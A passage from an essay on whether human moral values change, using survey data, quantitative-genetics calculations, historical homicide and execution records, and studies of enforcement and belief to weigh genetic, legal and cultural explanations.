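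Attitudes to race in the United States fit the prediction well. Gallup found that 4 percent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, when it first asked, and 94 percent approved in 2021. Kiley and Vaisey note that over 40 percent still wanted a law against such marriages in 1972, but thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. The Supreme Court struck down the remaining bans in 1967, when only about a fifth of Americans approved of these marriages, so the law changed well before most people's opinions did. In contrast, a majority already supported same-sex marriage before the court's 2015 ruling.

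Approval in principle did not always extend to policy. Rosenfeld writes that between 1964 and 1976 white Americans quickly came to accept that Black people could live wherever they could afford to. But white opposition to government aid for Black people grew in later decades.

The evidence on animals is more mixed. Gallup found that 32 percent of Americans in 2015 thought animals should have the same rights as people, up from 25 percent in 2008. Yet farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Judging by what people tell pollsters, animals have moved some way into the moral circle, but people still treat most farm animals as outside it.

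Psychologists have tried to measure the circle directly. In *Moral Expansiveness* (2016), Crimston and colleagues asked people to place 30 entities, among them relatives, foreigners, chickens, trees and murderers, in one of four zones. Each entity scores 3 in the inner circle of moral concern, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside the boundary, so totals can range from 0 to 90. People with higher totals volunteered more and were more willing to say they would give up their lives for strangers or animals. Scores vary widely among people alive today, but there are none from the Victorian period, so the scale can't show whether the circle has grown since Lecky wrote.

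Critics reply that the circle also shrinks. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that people who see only expansion overlook the beings that modern Westerners have excluded. Many earlier societies thought they had serious duties to their dead ancestors, to gods and to sacred places, and most modern Westerners feel few or none. A defender of Singer can answer that people stopped believing in spirits, which changed their factual beliefs but not their moral circle. That answer works for gods but less well for the wishes of the dead, since nobody doubts that the dead once lived and wanted things.

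Societies also sometimes include one group while excluding another. New York's constitution of 1821 removed almost all property requirements for white male voters but required Black men to own $250 in property to vote. This century, support for immigrants' rights has fallen in many countries while acceptance of gay people has grown. These cases are hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning steadily makes every society more inclusive. They fit better with the claim that culture carries values, because people can learn to exclude others as easily as they learn to include them.

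### Do people mean what they tell interviewers?

All of these surveys depend on honest answers. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months.

What people say can change rapidly with no change in what they value. Suppose ten people in a village all privately accept gay couples. The first will say so whatever happens, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. When the first speaks, all ten soon follow, and a visitor would report rapid moral change. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first speaks alone, and the visitor would report that the other nine are silent or hostile, even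 though everyone's private values are the same as before. Social pressure may have led some Americans to hide their tolerance in 1985 and others to hide their disapproval in 2018. If so, part of the recent fall in acceptance among Republicans could be people saying what they had thought for years.

Researchers can test whether people misreport their views in surveys by letting them answer without revealing themselves. In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive statement, but no one can tell which people do. Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk used this method in *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (2016) and found no sign that people were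 overstating their support. However, Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017) found that their online volunteers were about two-thirds more likely to object to an openly gay manager at work when they could do so secretly.

Voting is another private act. Maine voters rejected same-sex marriage by about 53 percent to 47 in 2009, then approved it by about the same margin in 2012. Turnout was higher in 2012, a presidential election year, so part of the swing came from different people voting. But fear of what the neighbours would think does not explain the swing, because the ballots were secret.

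A third check uses reactions that are hard to fake. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and those who are slower when "gay" shares a key with "good" than with "bad" get a score for anti-gay bias. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2019) analysed 4.4 million tests of bias against six groups. Between 2007 and 2016, average anti-gay bias fell by about a third and racial bias by about a sixth. Bias against old and disabled people barely changed, and bias against fat people grew. If people had only learned to give the approved answers, their reaction times should not have changed like this. However, the test-takers were volunteers on a website, and psychologists disagree about whether the test measures what people value or only associations they have picked up from their society.

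## Could genes have changed quickly enough?

For genes to change a population's average opinion, people on one side must leave more children than people on the other, and how many more depends on how far the average has to move. Animal breeders work this out with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

R, the response to selection, is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the difference between the trait's average among those who become parents and its average in their whole generation. The multiplier h², or heritability, is the fraction of the variation in the trait that comes from the additive effects of genes. It determines how much of the parents' difference reappears in their children.

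Suppose, for example, that only people of above-average height had children. These parents would be about 6 cm taller, on average, than the mean for their sex. *Some Uses of Models of Quantitative Genetic Selection in Social Science* (Weight and Harpending, 2016) takes h² for height to be 0.8, so the children would grow up about 5 cm taller than the generation before. The equation leaves out every other cause of change, such as better food, which could make children taller without selection.

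### The selection that acceptance would have needed

The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" rose from 13.6 percent in 1990 to 58.3 percent in 2018, a span of about one generation.

People either give this answer or they don't, whereas height varies along a scale. Geneticists handle yes-or-no traits by assuming a hidden scale with a cut-off. Here the scale is acceptance, which is assumed to follow a bell curve, and everyone above a fixed cut-off answers "not wrong at all". Distances along the scale are measured in standard deviations, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The cut-off is 1.10 standard deviations above the average when 13.6 percent of people are above it, and 0.21 below the average when 58.3 percent are. With the cut-off fixed, this means the average rose by about 1.3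 standard deviations.

Now suppose that h² is 0.4. Then S = 1.3 / 0.4, or about 3.3, which means that the parents of the next generation would have to be 3.3 standard deviations more accepting than their generation as a whole. The most efficient way to achieve this is truncation selection, in which nobody below some point on the scale has any children. Even then, only the most accepting one or two people in every thousand could be parents. A higher heritability would require less selection:

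| Assumed h² | Selection differential needed | Share of people who could be parents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 23% |

Even if children inherited all of their parents' difference, as the last row assumes, more than three-quarters of Americans would have had to stay childless because of their views. The table also understates how many would have had to stay childless, because many adults of 1990 were still alive and answering surveys in 2018. Their children could not have moved the national average by the full 1.3 standard deviations until the children had replaced them.

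Even deliberate breeding usually involves weaker selection than this. When the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness, his team typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed, according to Feldman (2014) in *Echoes of the Past*. If the team ranked the foxes perfectly, the selection differential was about 1.75, roughly half of what the change in American opinion would have needed.

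Selection may even have worked against acceptance of same-sex relations. *Political Attitude and Fertility*, which also uses the General Social Survey, finds that more conservative respondents have more children on average. Conservatives are generally less accepting of same-sex relations. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* notes that people with more egalitarian views on gender tend to have fewer children. If these differences in fertility had any genetic effect on opinion, it was probably in the opposite direction to the change that occurred.

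Attitudes to race changed even more. Approval of marriage between Black and white Americans rose from 4 to 94 percent in little more than two generations. On the same kind of scale, that is a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, so a genetic explanation would require even harsher selection in each generation than in the first example.

### How fast do human genes change?

Researchers can compare these requirements with measured rates of genetic change, often using polygenic scores. A person's polygenic score for a trait is the sum of many genetic variants they carry, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with the trait in people alive today.

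Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, calculated genetic scores for 33 traits in 409,629 British people. Across 30 years of births, several average scores drifted steadily by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. Acceptance of same-sex relations moved about 26 times as far in roughly the same time. Some of the drift may come from emigration, or from the use of medical study volunteers who are not a random sample of the country, rather than from selection. To look at selection more directly, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared people's scores with their number of children. People whose scores predicted more education and higher earnings had fewer children, but the effects were small.

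Selection is stronger on traits closely tied to childbearing. Women who have their first child early have more time to have others, so selection on age at first birth should be strong. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) used population records for Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Selection on age at first birth was 0.30 standard deviations per generation among women with only primary education and 0.14 among those with higher education. Even the larger figure is less than a tenth of the 3.3 in the example.

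Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They looked for variants that became steadily more common or more rare, beyond what migration and chance would explain, and found 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. The median selection coefficient, which measures how strongly selection favours or disfavours a variant, was 0.86 percent. At that strength, a variant at 50 percent frequency would gain at most about a fifth of a percentage point in a generation. Even a variant linked to coeliac disease, with a coefficient of 4.4 percent, took about 4,000 years to rise from almost nothing to 20 percent frequency.

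Many small genetic changes can add up. Akbari and colleagues also found that some polygenic scores shifted by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. The score for body fat fell by 1.04, while the score for household income rose by 1.12 and the score for intelligence tests by 0.74. At 29 years per generation, one standard deviation in ten thousand years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation. American opinion changed more than 400 times as fast.

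The variants with the clearest evidence of selection were several times more likely than comparable ones to affect blood, immunity and inflammation. Akbari and colleagues detected no such enrichment for behavioural traits. Selection could still have acted on behaviour, because thousands of variants may each influence a behavioural trait very slightly, and selection on any one of them would then be too weak to detect. The shifts in the scores for income and test results suggest that such selection did occur, though mostly more than 2,000 years ago.

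A rising score shows that variants associated with a trait today became more common, but not that the trait itself changed or that selection favoured it. Bronze Age villagers had no household income in the modern sense and didn't spend years at school. The variants that predict more schooling also overlap heavily with variants that protect against type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on how people's bodies handled food. Some of a score's predictive power may come from the way parents raise their children, since parents provide both genes and a home environment. A score for schooling also doesn't measure moral views such as opposition to slavery. These studies measure the usual speed of genetic change in humans, but they can't identify genes for moral views.

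### Executions and the English homicide rate

The anthropologists Peter Frost and Henry Harpending make the strongest case for genetic change in moral behaviour within historical times. In *Western Europe, State Formation, and Genetic Pacification* (2015), they argue that the English became less violent partly because the state killed so many violent men before they could have children.

Marginal Revolution's *Politically Incorrect Paper of the Day* quotes the core of Frost and Harpending's calculation. Between 1500 and 1750, the English homicide rate fell about tenfold, from 20–40 to 2–4 a year per 100,000 people. In each generation the courts executed 0.5 to 1 percent of all men, and about as many died at the scene of a crime or in prison awaiting trial. Frost and Harpending assume that these men were the most violent 1 to 2 percent and that they left no children.

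On a bell curve, the top 1 percent lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and the top 2 percent more than 2.05. Removing them lowers the average of those who remain. The size of the drop is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the share of men left:

top 1 percent removed: 0.0267 / 0.99 = 0.027 standard deviations

top 2 percent removed: 0.0484 / 0.98 = 0.049 standard deviations

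Frost and Harpending estimate that the fall in homicide required a selection differential of 0.08 per generation. Executions could account for between a third and a little over half of that differential.

The figures of 0.027 and 0.049 are values of S, so multiplying them by heritability (h²) gives the change in the next generation. The 0.08 is a fair comparison only if it is also a value of S. It probably is, because Harpending's lecture slides, *Quantitative Genetics*, reach the same figure with h² at 0.5. But the slides use a fall from 50 to 0.5 homicides per 100,000 over 800 years, and they mistakenly use the bell-curve positions for rates per 10,000. The correct positions give a result of about 0.07.

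The homicide rate fell faster between 1500 and 1750, from 30 to about 3 per 100,000. That is a shift of about 0.58 standard deviations, or 0.058 in each of ten generations. If heritability (h²) is 0.5, this requires a selection differential of about 0.12 per generation. Executions would supply only between a quarter and two-fifths of that, enough to lower the rate to somewhere between 12 and 18 per 100,000.

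Even that is generous, because children also inherit genes from their mothers, and the courts executed few women. S is an average over both parents, so if selection acted only on fathers, the effect would halve and the rate would fall only to about 19 to 23. The reduction would be smaller if violent men tended to marry women from violent families.

Marginal Revolution objects instead that executed criminals probably did have children. Frost replied on his blog, Evo and Proud, in *How many were already fathers?* (2015), using a 1735 book of life stories of criminals hanged in the early eighteenth century. Of 198 people, only 32 had known children when they died. More than half were under 30, at a time when Englishmen first married at about 27 on average. Some may have had children they did not know about or did not acknowledge, but this is reasonable evidence that the assumption is roughly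 right.

It also creates a difficulty that Frost himself raises. These men might have had few children even if they had lived. In that case selection was still acting against them, but executing them added little to it.

The assumption that the executed were the most violent men is less well supported. In the same book, only 34 of the 198 died for murder, while 111 died for robbery and 37 for theft. Frost argues in Evo and Proud's *In the wrong place at the wrong time?* (2015) that many robbers had also killed people, and that juries considered a man's character and record as well as the charge. But he concedes that the executed probably came from something less than the most violent 16 percent of men, with a strong skew towards the top 1 percent. If the courts had picked at random from that 16 percent, the selection differential would fall to between 0.015 and 0.031. The skew would make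 the true figure somewhat higher.

Frost thinks other errors may lead the model to understate the effect of executions. It assumes that each executed man would have killed only one person, but some had killed many. In a later post on Evo and Proud, he admits that the estimate could be wrong in either direction and proposes checking it by looking for changes in DNA from medieval and later graves. Until somebody does this, nobody knows whether English genes changed as the model requires. Frost and Harpending also acknowledge that policing, schools and changing manners helped restrain violence over the same centuries.

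If genes explained the entire fall in homicide, the average propensity for violence would have fallen by 0.058 standard deviations per generation. American acceptance of same-sex relations moved by 1.3 standard deviations per generation, more than twenty times as fast. Even if Frost and Harpending's theory is completely right, it can't serve as a model for changes that fast.

### Slower changes and constant drives

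Weak selection can produce a large change over many generations. Weight and Harpending apply the threshold method to a longer period, from 1300 to 1900, when a typical European homicide rate fell from 40 to 1 per 100,000. That is a shift of 0.9 standard deviations over 24 generations, or about 0.04 per generation. They call a genetic explanation plausible but don't claim that genes account for most of the decline.

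Feldman disagrees in a review of a book by the journalist Nicholas Wade, which made similar claims about the English between 1200 and 1800 and used Belyaev's foxes to show that behaviour can evolve quickly. He argues that natural selection on humans is orders of magnitude weaker than the selection on the foxes, and that few evolutionists would think 25 generations enough. He is right that we can learn little about medieval England from the foxes. But Weight and Harpending need far less selection than Belyaev used, so the comparison doesn't refute them. The dispute depends on whether violent people left fewer descendants, century after century, and the evidence on that is thin.

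The same method can count against a genetic explanation. Weight and Harpending compared personality tests of 25 young Amish men, members of a traditional Protestant community in Indiana, with those of 25 neighbours who weren't Amish. About 10 percent of Amish youths leave the community in each generation. If those who leave are the least suited to Amish life, those who stay average 0.2 standard deviations higher in "Amishness", and with h² at 0.5 their children average 0.1 higher. The gap between the two groups was 2.8 standard deviations, which would take 28 generations, or 700 years, to build up. The Amish have kept apart in America for no more than about ten generations. Weight and Harpending conclude that upbringing and other social forces produced most of the gap. The samples were small, but only a very large error would change that conclusion.

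Genetic change can also follow cultural change. Weight and Harpending describe an experiment in which the biologist Conrad Waddington treated flies with ether, which made some of them develop a second thorax, the middle part of the body. He bred from the affected flies, and after 20 generations some flies developed a second thorax without any ether. Similarly, if a society began punishing violence for purely cultural reasons, selection might, over many centuries, favour people who find restraint easy.

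Selection therefore cannot have caused moral changes that took only one or two generations, though it may have contributed to some that took twenty or thirty. The breeder's equation also doesn't measure innate influences that stayed the same, such as the desire for approval, because R, the change in a trait's average per generation, is zero for these.

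## Did violence fall because values changed or because laws were enforced?

Western Europeans now kill one another at a small fraction of the medieval rate, and genetic change can explain at most part of that decline. The rest may have occurred because states deterred people who were as willing to use violence as ever, or because people learned to restrain themselves and to find cruelty repellent.

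### How historians count medieval killings

Historians estimate homicide rates from before national statistics using court files, lists of people banished for killing, and the reports of coroners, the officials who examined suspicious deaths. In 1278, for example, royal judges in London recorded 145 killings since their last visit 25 years earlier, or about six a year. The annual rate was about 15 per 100,000 people if the city had 40,000 residents, or about 7 if it had 80,000, as some historians think.

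*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) collects about 390 estimates of this kind from more than ninety publications, adds modern national statistics, and averages the results by region. The table gives killings per 100,000 people a year. An asterisk marks averages of fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
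| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 56* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 32* |
| 1750–1799 | 1 | 4 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

English records are missing between the late fourteenth and the mid-sixteenth century, so nobody knows when homicide began to fall in England. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) plots each of a later set of Eisner's figures at the midpoint of its period, which makes the decline look smoother than the evidence warrants.

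The records also miss many killings. In Amsterdam, a comparison of court files with inspections of dead bodies suggests that as few as one homicide in ten may have brought a suspect to court. Courts later became better at catching killers, so this gap makes the decline look smaller than it was. A change of source can make the decline look larger. German rates seem to plunge soon after 1400, when historians have to switch from lists of banished suspects to records of trials. *Hard numbers*, a critical reassessment of the decline, points out that the method assumes authorities punished and recorded killings fairly consistently. Eisner himself treats homicide as a sign of serious violence only.

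Better medicine may also explain part of the fall in homicide, because some victims who would once have died of their wounds now survive. Eisner reports that this effect can be estimated from how long victims took to die, since modern doctors could save most of those who lived for more than a day. About half of victims lived that long in mid-nineteenth-century New York, and about 30 percent did in seventeenth-century Castile. Modern medicine might therefore have halved the medieval homicide rate, but the rate fell between tenfold and fiftyfold. Most of the fall also came before the late nineteenth century, at a time when doctors could do little for the wounded.

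### Fear of the law or a change of heart

Around 1400, a Zurich butcher named Welti Oechen fatally stabbed another butcher who had insulted his family. The judges called it an "honorable manslaughter". Oechen paid a fine to the victim's family and went on living respectably. Two centuries later, courts across Europe treated such killings as serious crimes. If enforcement explains the decline in violence, later butchers were just as proud and hot-tempered but held back because they feared execution.

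The German sociologist Norbert Elias thought that stronger states also changed people's character. In *The Civilizing Process* (1939) he argued that kings disarmed their nobles and drew them to court, where a man who lost his temper could lose his position. Growing trade also made more people depend on the goodwill of strangers. People restrained themselves at first out of prudence and later out of habit, and other classes copied the manners of the nobility. The psychologist Steven Pinker built on this in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He gives the state much of the credit for the fall in homicide, but he also argues that reading, commerce and reasoned argument widened people's sympathies, especially from the eighteenth century on, and made cruelty disgusting to them.

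Both accounts start with stronger states, so the key test is what happens when enforcement disappears. Violence should return within days if only fear of punishment held people back, but if people have come to value restraint, any loss of that restraint should take years.

Comparing states gives some support to Elias's view, though not to his emphasis on coercion. Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants and stayed violent, while England had few means of coercion and became peaceful early. As violence declined, the people who fought also changed. Nobles made up about 4 percent of Venice's population in the fourteenth century and committed 22 percent of its recorded assaults, but in later centuries the upper classes of northern Europe largely withdrew from violence. Fights between men over honour became less common, and by the late nineteenth century more than half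 of English killings took place within families, compared with less than a tenth in the Middle Ages. Eisner suggests in *Modernity Strikes Back?* that ideals of how to live, passed on by culture, may explain such long-term shifts.

Violence may have fallen without people coming to care more about each other's lives. Eisner notes that homicide fell most where people trusted the state and thought it legitimate. Someone who expects a fair hearing in court has less need of a reputation for revenge, and may stop fighting for that reason alone.

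Recent figures give reason not to treat homicide rates as a direct measure of values. *Unravelling the Homicide Drop* (Aarten and Liem, 2021) reports that rates across Western Europe rose from the 1950s to the early 1990s, and that the average European rate has since fallen by 37 percent. In the Netherlands, the rate fell from a peak of 1.83 per 100,000 in the 1990s to 0.62 in 2016. One theory the paper discusses is that young men now spend more of their evenings indoors, often online, and so have fewer chances to get into fights. This could reduce homicide without better values or stricter policing.

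### When enforcement lapses

On 7 October 1969, all 3,800 Montreal police officers went on strike. Robbers hit the first bank by 11:20 that morning, according to Time's *Canada*. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)* counts seven bank robberies, more than 30 armed hold-ups and over 450 break-ins that day. That evening, a crowd of up to 800 people attacked a limousine company's garage, and a provincial police corporal was shot dead. Pinker, who was a teenager in the city, later wrote that the day ended his belief in anarchism.

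The Montreal strike is weaker evidence than it looks. Provincial police and soldiers were still on duty, and the city already had a run of bank robberies and bombings before the strike. Even if each break-in involved three people, only about one Montrealer in 900 took part. We can also learn almost nothing about killing from the strike, because even at the homicide rate of medieval England, a population of about 1.2 million would have expected less than one homicide that day. Montreal is good evidence that some people steal as soon as they can get away with it, but most of the others may have behaved well or stayed at home.

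Finland had a longer lapse in law enforcement. *Forensic psychiatry in Finland* (Seppänen, Joelsson and colleagues, 2020) gives a homicide rate of over 60 per 100,000 in 1918, the year of its civil war, and 1.11 in 2017, the lowest on record. The high figure fits the enforcement account, since the state had just broken apart. But civil war also spreads weapons and grudges, and killings connected with the war may have raised the total. Finland had long been more violent than its neighbours. Most of its homicides today follow drunken quarrels, and at least one person involved was drunk in 82 percent of homicides between 2010 and 2015. Alcohol weakens self-control, so this gives some support to Elias's view that self-control usually prevents such deaths.

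Diplomats' unpaid parking tickets provide a cleaner test. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let United Nations diplomats in New York ignore parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) uses this immunity to compare officials from 149 countries who did similar jobs in the same few streets. In about five years, the diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. In November 2002, the city began taking the diplomatic plates off cars with several unpaid tickets.

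| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Before the crackdown, diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. Moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80 percent fewer violations. There were plenty of exceptions, including Kuwait, whose diplomats left many tickets unpaid despite a better than average score, and Colombia, whose diplomats left few unpaid despite a poor one. Still, many officials obeyed the rule for years when they faced no penalty for breaking it, as the theory of learned restraint predicts.

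But parking violations rose the longer diplomats stayed in New York, and they rose fastest, in proportion, among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who had started from a very low level. Some of these diplomats may have obeyed the rules because they feared trouble at home. Fisman and Miguel doubt this was the main reason, since a search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories on the subject, and early offenders did not leave their posts any sooner. Ambassadors could still have warned diplomats privately.

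After New York began enforcing parking rules against UN diplomats in late 2002, their violations fell by more than 98 percent. Someone who saw only the figures from 2003 onwards would have thought that Egyptian and Norwegian diplomats had much the same attitude to parking rules, although the Egyptians had broken them far more often before enforcement. Similarly, a low homicide rate can reflect a belief that killing is wrong, fear of punishment, or both.

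### Cruelty that was legal

Fear of the law cannot explain why people turned against violence that the law allowed, or that the state itself carried out. Prussia abolished the torture of suspects in 1754, Austria in 1776, and France in stages during the 1780s. Reformers such as Cesare Beccaria, whose *On Crimes and Punishments* appeared in 1764, condemned it as cruel and useless. The legal historian John Langbein argues, however, that judges had already stopped needing torture. Under the old rules a court could impose death only with two eyewitnesses or a confession, which gave judges a reason to extract confessions. Once they could send a suspect to the galleys or a workhouse on weaker evidence, torture lost most of its purpose. Langbein's argument explains why abolition was easy better than it explains why later generations found torture revolting.

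Public executions fit Pinker's account less well than they first appear to, because officials and educated people seem to have lost their taste for them well before everyone else. England moved hangings inside prison walls in 1868, after decades of complaints from people such as Charles Dickens, who was appalled by the crowd's laughter at a hanging in 1849. In the United States, about 20,000 people came to see the last public hanging, in Kentucky in 1936.

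Opposition to animal baiting also grew while the sport was legal, so the later ban cannot explain it. Samuel Pepys watched bulls fight dogs in 1666 and called it "a very rude and nasty pleasure". Canning defended baiting in 1800, but by the time Parliament banned it in 1835, campaigners had founded a society against cruelty to animals.

Attitudes to hitting children are the best evidence, because pollsters recorded them. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that a child sometimes needs "a good, hard spanking" fell from about 84 percent in 1986 to about 70 percent in 2012, although spanking by parents remained legal in every state. In Sweden, support for physical punishment fell from about half of adults in 1965 to about a third in 1971, eight years before Sweden became the first country to ban it.

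### Can punishment teach values?

Enforcement may itself change values, so the two explanations need not compete. Suppose a town starts hanging men who kill in brawls. The first generation controls its temper out of fear. Its children rarely see a knife fight, and the adults around them praise men who walk away. By the third generation, people find drawing a knife shameful, and the threat of hanging hardly affects their behavior. This is a simplified version of Elias's mechanism, and it resembles the earlier example of the girl who came to value obedience because adults smiled when she obeyed.

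In a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, law enforcement instead weakens conscience. Teaching a child to be honest takes effort, which parents make because they care how the child will behave. If the state will catch cheats anyway, parents have less reason to make that effort, and the next generation grows up with less conscience than the last.

*The Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (Lowes, Nunn and colleagues, 2017) tests these ideas against each other by comparing two neighboring peoples in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An outsider named Shyaam founded the Kuba Kingdom there in the early seventeenth century. It had taxes, a police force, and courts with juries and appeals. Rivers determined most of its borders, and across one of them lived the Lele, who shared the central Kuba's ancestry and earlier culture but never had a state.

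Lowes and colleagues studied 499 people, 80 of them Kuba, in the city of Kananga, about 300 kilometres by road from the old capital. Each sat alone in a tent with 30 banknotes and a die with three black and three white sides. Before each roll, the player silently chose a colour to stand for themselves, then put one note in their own envelope or in someone else's according to the result. Nobody could catch an individual cheating, but honest players would give away about 1,500 of the 3,000 francs on average. Players actually gave away an average of 1,002 francs, and the Kuba gave about 110 francs less than the others.

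In a second game, players could steal some of the money. About 8 of the 80 Kuba did so (10 percent), compared with about 16 of the 419 other players (3.8 percent), so the result depends on very few people. But the die game showed a difference in the same direction, and that difference was larger when Lowes and colleagues compared the central Kuba only with the Lele.

These results fit Tabellini's model and contradict Elias. Kuba parents were also about 16 percentage points less likely than Lele parents to say that children should learn obedience, responsibility and other qualities connected with following rules. There was no reliable difference for qualities such as imagination. The Lele seem to have stronger scruples about rules, but in the past they had more quarrels and violence than the Kuba. A well-policed society can evidently be more orderly than its neighbour even if its members care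 less about behaving well.

The study covers only one kingdom, and cheating at a game is very different from violence. Elias may still be right about Europe, where churches and schools taught self-discipline while courts punished violence. For the wider question of whether culture carries values, the direction of the effect matters less than how long it lasted. People who had left the kingdom, or whose families had, still differed from their neighbours in the same city, most plausibly because parents had passed the difference on.

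### Has violence really declined?

Some critics reject the premise that violence fell. The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied two thousand years of wars and found that a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. Wars that killed at least ten million people, after scaling to today's population, have come more than a century apart on average, so several decades without one are no evidence that the risk has fallen. Pinker replies that he never promised the peace would last and that he had himself described how unevenly war deaths are distributed. The objection is strong against claims about war but barely weakens the evidence from homicide figures, which come from thousands of separate quarrels.

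*The Darker Angels of Our Nature* (2021), edited by the historians Philip Dwyer and Mark Micale, accuses Pinker of exaggerating medieval cruelty, relying on poor sources, and leaving out some forms of violence, including much of what Europeans did in their colonies. The medieval homicide estimates hold up reasonably well against the first two charges, since they come from many archives and show the same direction of change. The third charge is harder to answer. Around 1900, when Belgium and the Netherlands had fewer than two homicides a year per 100,000 people, agents of the Belgian king's Congo Free State were flogging, mutilating and killing Africans to make them collect rubber.

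## Did people change what they value or what they believe?

Between about 1450 and 1750, courts in Europe and its colonies executed some 40,000 to 60,000 people for witchcraft. Britain's Witchcraft Act of 1735 abolished the crime and made it an offence to pretend to have magical powers. Hardly anyone in Britain now wants the executions back, but this doesn't prove that people there are kinder than their ancestors. C. S. Lewis pointed out in *Mere Christianity* (1952) that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing that witches existed. He added that nobody would call a man humane for giving up mousetraps because he thought there were no mice in his house.

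If the other great moral changes were like this one, the argument from speed fails at its first step, because people would have cared about the same ends all along and only learned new facts. The philosopher Richard Boyd comes close to this view, claiming that agreement about non-moral facts would remove almost all everyday moral disagreement.

If only people's beliefs changed, an AI meant to share human values would be easier to build, because a machine given the right values could keep learning the facts itself. If values change too, its designers must also work out whose values to copy and from what period.

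The history of the witch trials mostly supports Lewis. In 1610 the Spanish Inquisition burned several Basques as witches. One of the judges, Alonso de Salazar Frías, then travelled through the region, took statements from about 1,800 people, and found no evidence that any of them had practised witchcraft. The Inquisition tightened its rules of proof in 1614 and almost entirely stopped executing people for witchcraft. Salazar had shown only that the courts could not find any witches, not that witches were impossible or that they deserved mercy.

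Where people still believed in witches, they still persecuted them. In 1751, sixteen years after the Witchcraft Act, a crowd in Hertfordshire drowned Ruth Osborne as a witch, and the authorities hanged one of its leaders. But changed beliefs may not fully explain the change in conduct. Someone in Britain today who became convinced that a neighbour was killing children by magic would probably want her imprisoned rather than tortured and burned.

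### The same act, seen differently

The Gestalt psychologist Karl Duncker turned this kind of explanation into a general theory in 1939. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* gives his example of lending money at interest. In biblical times people usually borrowed because they were desperate, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism people often borrow to invest, and interest gives the lender a share of the profit. Duncker concluded that lending at interest had become a different act, while people's view of exploitation had not changed.

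Solomon Asch developed the argument in 1952. He held that to show that two peoples differ in their basic values, one has to find them judging the same situation in opposite ways. He described a society in which sons killed their parents while the parents were still healthy. These people expected to spend the afterlife in whatever condition they died in, so a son could kill his father out of the same devotion that makes other sons pay for a nurse, even though the act looks like contempt to anyone unaware of the belief.

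Ragsdale applies Duncker's theory to abortion, tracing the dispute to different beliefs about whether a fetus is fully human. But people who agree on every biological detail can still disagree about that, because "fully human" partly means "entitled to protection". If moral status counts as part of how someone understands an act, every difference in values will also be a difference in understanding, and no evidence could count against the theory. Ragsdale also asked people to explain values they had ranked, and found that those who put equality first described it very differently from those who put it last. They may have ranked it differently because they understood it differently, or those who disliked equality may have described it in unflattering terms.

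Duncker's explanation is most useful when researchers can identify the factual belief separately from the moral verdict. According to Rottman and Young's *Mechanisms of Moral Development* (2014), children rely on such beliefs to interpret what they see people do. Even when researchers can separate the two, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that they still have to show that the difference in belief best explains each dispute.

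### Looking for a disagreement without a difference in facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that no factual belief could explain. He lived among the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told him, "Nobody objects to this."

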